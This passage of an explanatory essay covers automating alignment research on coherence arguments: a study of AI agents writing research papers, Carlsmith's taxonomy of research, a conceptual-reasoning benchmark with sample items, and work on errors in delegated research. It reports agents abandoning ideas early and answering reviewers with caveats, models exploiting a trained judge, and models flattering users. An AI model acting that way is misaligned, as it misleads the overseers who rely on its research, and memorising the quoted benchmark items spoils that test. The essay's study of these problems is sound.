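Many experiments on coherence need only language models and computing time, so AI agents could run them from start to finish. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this kind of work, using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data.

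An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with web access, rented processors and $3,000 in model credit. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Its advantage is that the graders know the question very well and the agents can't look up the answer.

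The graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the software that ran them. But they gave up on good ideas too early. The agent studying personas planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small tests, and never made a major change in direction afterward. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Its grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

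The agents also had AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of self-review. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, not by reconsidering their data or methods. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent. The AI reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human graders later made, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave major and minor points about the same weight. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it. They add that two bad papers can't show this, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

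Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI system had written them. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared. Stronger models have come out since, so the results are better evidence of what goes wrong than of what agents still can't do.

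The same failures would badly damage research on coherence. Suppose someone asks an agent whether language models have preferential gaps. The agent might have the models compare fifty pairs of outcomes, allow only A or B as answers, find that they always choose, and report that their preferences are complete. If a reviewer objected, the agent could add that the finding holds only for forced choices. The report would then be accurate but useless, because a forced choice can't reveal a gap unless the experimenter also tests slightly improved versions of the options.

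### Carlsmith's distinction and the concepts inside experiments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies research by how people can evaluate it. In some work, they mainly check whether a number went up, such as a model's test score. In what he calls normal science, they check claims against experiments or proofs. In conceptual research, they can only think about a claim and argue over it. Much alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, is normal science in his view, but he counts efforts to formalize agency as conceptual research.

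Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating the empirical part, because people have a good record of telling good science from bad. Their record in philosophy and forecasting the distant future is much weaker, and disagreements there last a long time. He notes that philosophers often agree about which work is high-quality even when they disagree about the answer, but he finds even that level of agreement worrying.

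On his scheme, checking whether a model's choices are transitive and checking a representation theorem are both normal science, while deciding whether an agent with a preferential gap is irrational counts as conceptual research.

Some readers objected that this makes normal science look too easy. One cited two figures for how long a nerve cell takes to reabsorb a chemical signal, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would reproduce both numbers. The reader attributed the difference to a false assumption behind one of the measurements, and said the faster figure is for how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells. Finding the error requires asking whether the experiment measures what it is meant to measure.

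Research on coherence has the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively models chose. In one experiment by Hägele and colleagues, a mistake a model made every time could have counted as variance. Rerunning these studies exactly would produce the same numbers.

The distinction survives this objection, because Carlsmith defines conceptual research by the methods available for evaluating it, not by the kind of thinking it takes. Einstein needed a conceptual leap to reach relativity, but experiments could test the theory, so it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense. Similarly, once someone suggests that forced choices hide gaps, an experimenter can check by adding a dollar to each option. The objection does show that an agent can be very good at running experiments and still not think of that suggestion. It also points to an asymmetry in reviews,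 since a researcher can usually verify a flaw that an AI reviewer points out but can't verify a report that there are no flaws.

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve how conceptual work is evaluated. For instance, researchers could test methods for supervising AI judgments in fields where they already know the right answers, then use the best methods elsewhere. Whether this would help with a word like "agent" depends on how well methods that work on questions with known answers also work on questions without them.

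### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic released a measure of how well AI models handle questions that neither experiments nor proofs can practically settle. The measure combines three tests (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026).

| Test | Contents | Weight | Estimated highest achievable score |
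|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts, with expert ratings | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 567 checked constraints on the consistency of a model's answers | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 20% | about 100 |

A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. The estimated ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. As of August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Leading models' scores had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to approach the LMCA ceiling about a year later.

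LMCA rests on the idea that people can agree about the quality of an argument even when they disagree about its conclusion. One text in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since the premise only reports what someone believes. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9. The experts gave between 0.95 and 1 to another critique, which locates the moral claim in the second premise, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do.

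According to the research organization Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' ratings. A model can therefore do well just by separating good arguments from bad ones. Suppose the experts rate four critiques 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and a model rates them 0.1, 0, 0.9 and 0.8. The correlation is 0.97, although the model puts both close pairs in the wrong order. In a dispute between capable people, such as Thornley and Wentworth, most of the arguments are at least fairly good, so judging the dispute depends on the close comparisons.

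### What agreement with a few experts shows

One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. Since there are only 2,140 ratings, more than half of the arguments were rated only once. A high LMCA score is therefore mostly evidence that a model agrees with Cooper.

To check that her ratings weren't idiosyncratic, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments and then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements. They were told to change a rating only for a reason, not merely because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues report that nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters came to agree closely about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views of its conclusion. This is good evidence that people's judgments of arguments don't depend only on which side they are on.

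Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters interpreted a text differently and found each other's readings implausible. In another, they disagreed about whether the text had already taken the critique's point into account. The third was about how compelling a thought experiment was. It matters most here because disputes over coherence arguments often depend on thought experiments, such as Allais's gambles and the choice between the egg and the album. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' own intuitions influenced how they rated such arguments and that other raters might have produced different results.

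Coherence arguments can affect the ratings. One text compares choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child with deafening a baby. A critique replies that an act is wrong only if it is worse for someone, and the chosen child would not otherwise have existed. Many people find that principle appealing, but it faces objections, including Dutch book arguments. The raters had to decide how much to count those objections against the critique's initial appeal, and they didn't always agree. If a model learned from their ratings and then judged whether Dutch books show anything about rationality, its verdict might partly repeat the raters' answer.

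Training on expert ratings makes models better judges. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on LMCA. Among critiques that the human expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the untrained model gave a rating of at least 0.9 to 29% of those written by AI and 10% of those written by people. After training, it rated none of them that high, and it remained a better judge than the untrained model when the researchers reworded the critiques. They still expect problems if other models are trained to score well with a judge like this one, because those models may learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

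DTBench asks about situations in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents, such as copies of itself, will do. It scores 407 questions and leaves unscored another 130 about a model's attitudes, which Epoch AI says have no objectively correct answers. Some of these concern Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you not to take a second box, which holds a smaller sum. Whether you should take one box or both is disputed, so a model's answer doesn't affect its score. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the scored questions right, while random guessing gets 40%. A model can therefore know almost perfectly what each theory of choice implies without showing which theory is correct.

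### Whether the consistency test assumes completeness

ACCoRD measures whether a model's answers fit together. For example, the experimenters ask one copy of a model how likely A is, and another copy how likely A and B are to both be true. The constraint is that the second answer must not be higher than the first. There are 18 types of constraint, all using either numerical probabilities or preference orderings. The announcement doesn't list the types, so it doesn't show whether any of them assumes completeness.

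Some possible constraints would and others would not. A rule that a model must never strictly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A is compatible with preferential gaps if the model may answer that it can't rank two options. If the model has to rank everything, the rule penalizes gaps. Suppose separate copies of a model compare the egg with the album, the album with the egg plus a dollar, and the egg plus a dollar with the egg. The model has gaps in the first two comparisons, so those two copies pick at random. A quarter of the time, the first picks the egg over the album and the second picks the album over the egg plus a dollar. The third always picks the egg plus a dollar over the egg, so the three answers then form a cycle.

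Numerical probabilities raise a similar problem. Someone may think the evidence supports any probability between 0.2 and 0.6 and that nothing justifies a more exact figure. If two copies of a model whose outputs reflect this view each had to give a single number, one might give 0.3 for A and the other 0.5 for A and B together. The test would count this as an inconsistency, although it might come only from the demand for an exact number.

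Anyone using the index to choose an AI judge for this dispute should therefore examine its constraints first. They could simulate an agent that has gaps but otherwise reasons perfectly, and count how many constraints it breaks. If the agent breaks many, the index would favor judges that behave as one side says every rational agent should. Using those constraints in training would create the same problem as penalizing violations of the axioms.

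### Errors that reviewers don't notice

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute are more pessimistic than Carlsmith about delegating research to AI. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even AI agents that are not trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a new AI system is safe. The mistakes would come from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, while deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more advanced model is much harder to supervise.

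People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. If developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as choosing a file name that reveals a test's purpose to the model being tested. They can produce far more work than reviewers can read carefully, and some of their arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

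Science usually recovers from bad judgments because later experiments expose them. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, but experiments and Einstein's theory later led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if people wrongly conclude that a very powerful AI system is safe, they may not get a second chance. Anyone who relies on a coherence argument, or on its refutation, to predict such a system's behavior takes the same risk.

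Even if every study is sound by its own standards, people can make mistakes when they combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Together the papers look very convincing, but they are much less convincing if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave.

A shared flaw can greatly raise the chance that every study is wrong. Suppose ten studies find that large models have complete preferences, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all the studies use forced choices, and there is a 20% chance that forced choices hide gaps, then the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 20%. An AI system that ran a thousand more studies in the same format would not reduce that chance. The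 theorems that lead to expected utility have a similar weakness, because they all assume completeness.

Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share errors because they have the same training. Using models from several companies would only partly help, since companies train on much of the same text. If most of their training text on rational choice treats expected utility as the standard, asking ten models whether rationality requires completeness may provide little more evidence than asking one.

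One proposed remedy is to break a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help, but note that some of the smaller judgments will also be difficult and that existing methods don't cover how to combine answers whose errors are related. In the dispute about completeness, a person can easily check whether Gustafsson's money pump uses the premise that only the options still open should guide a choice. But whether to accept that premise may be no easier to judge than whether completeness is rational, even though it is a smaller question.

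### Making delegated work checkable

People who give this work to AI systems can make errors easier to find by having both sides state their predictions before anyone chooses a definition. An agent can calculate twenty measures of coherence in an afternoon. If each independently has a 5% chance of showing a spurious trend with model size, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Whoever picks a measure afterward can easily pick that one, and probably find a good argument that it is the best definition of coherence.

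Predictions also help show what a dispute is about. Suppose a supporter of coherence arguments gives an 80% chance that larger models will behave less as if they had preferential gaps, and a critic gives 40%. If they do, the odds should shift by a factor of two toward the view behind the supporter's prediction. But if the two sides make the same predictions about every proposed experiment, more experiments won't resolve their disagreement, which is probably about words or standards.

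Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their coauthors for predictions before sharing any results. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Without these records, people could easily have said afterward that the results were obvious.

Definitions also need testing before anyone proves theorems about them. The two sides could agree on how a good definition of a powerful agent should classify easy cases, such as a stone, a chess program and the twitching robot. The history version would fail because it misclassifies the robot. An AI system could test hundreds of candidate definitions against these cases and keep the few that pass. People would still have to read the final definition and theorem, but these would usually be much shorter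 than the proof.

When no test can settle a question, it helps to ask an AI system for the strongest case on each side instead of a verdict. One copy of a model could be prompted to argue that rationality requires completeness and another that it doesn't, and people who hold each view could then judge whether theirs was represented well. Thornley would quickly notice if the case against requiring completeness left out the rule against choosing something worse than an option already turned down. The user can also repeat the request while appearing to favor the other side. If the model's assessment changes to match, it is based on what the user seems to want to hear.

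A finding of no errors is hard to verify, so reviewers should be tested on papers with planted errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. For coherence arguments, the first team could slip an assumption of completeness into some proofs and remove the option to decline from some experiments. The share of planted errors that the second team found would be a useful measure of how well it finds errors of those kinds, but not of how well it finds errors that nobody thought to plant.

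Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing agents on finished research too recent for them to have seen in training. Thornley's 2023 essay would make a good example. A model trained only on earlier text could read Omohundro's 2007 derivation and list every unstated assumption the argument needs. Researchers already know one correct answer, which is that the derivation treats any preferences without cycles as a complete ranking. A model that found this assumption would have done a small piece of conceptual research that people could check, and it might find others that critics have missed.
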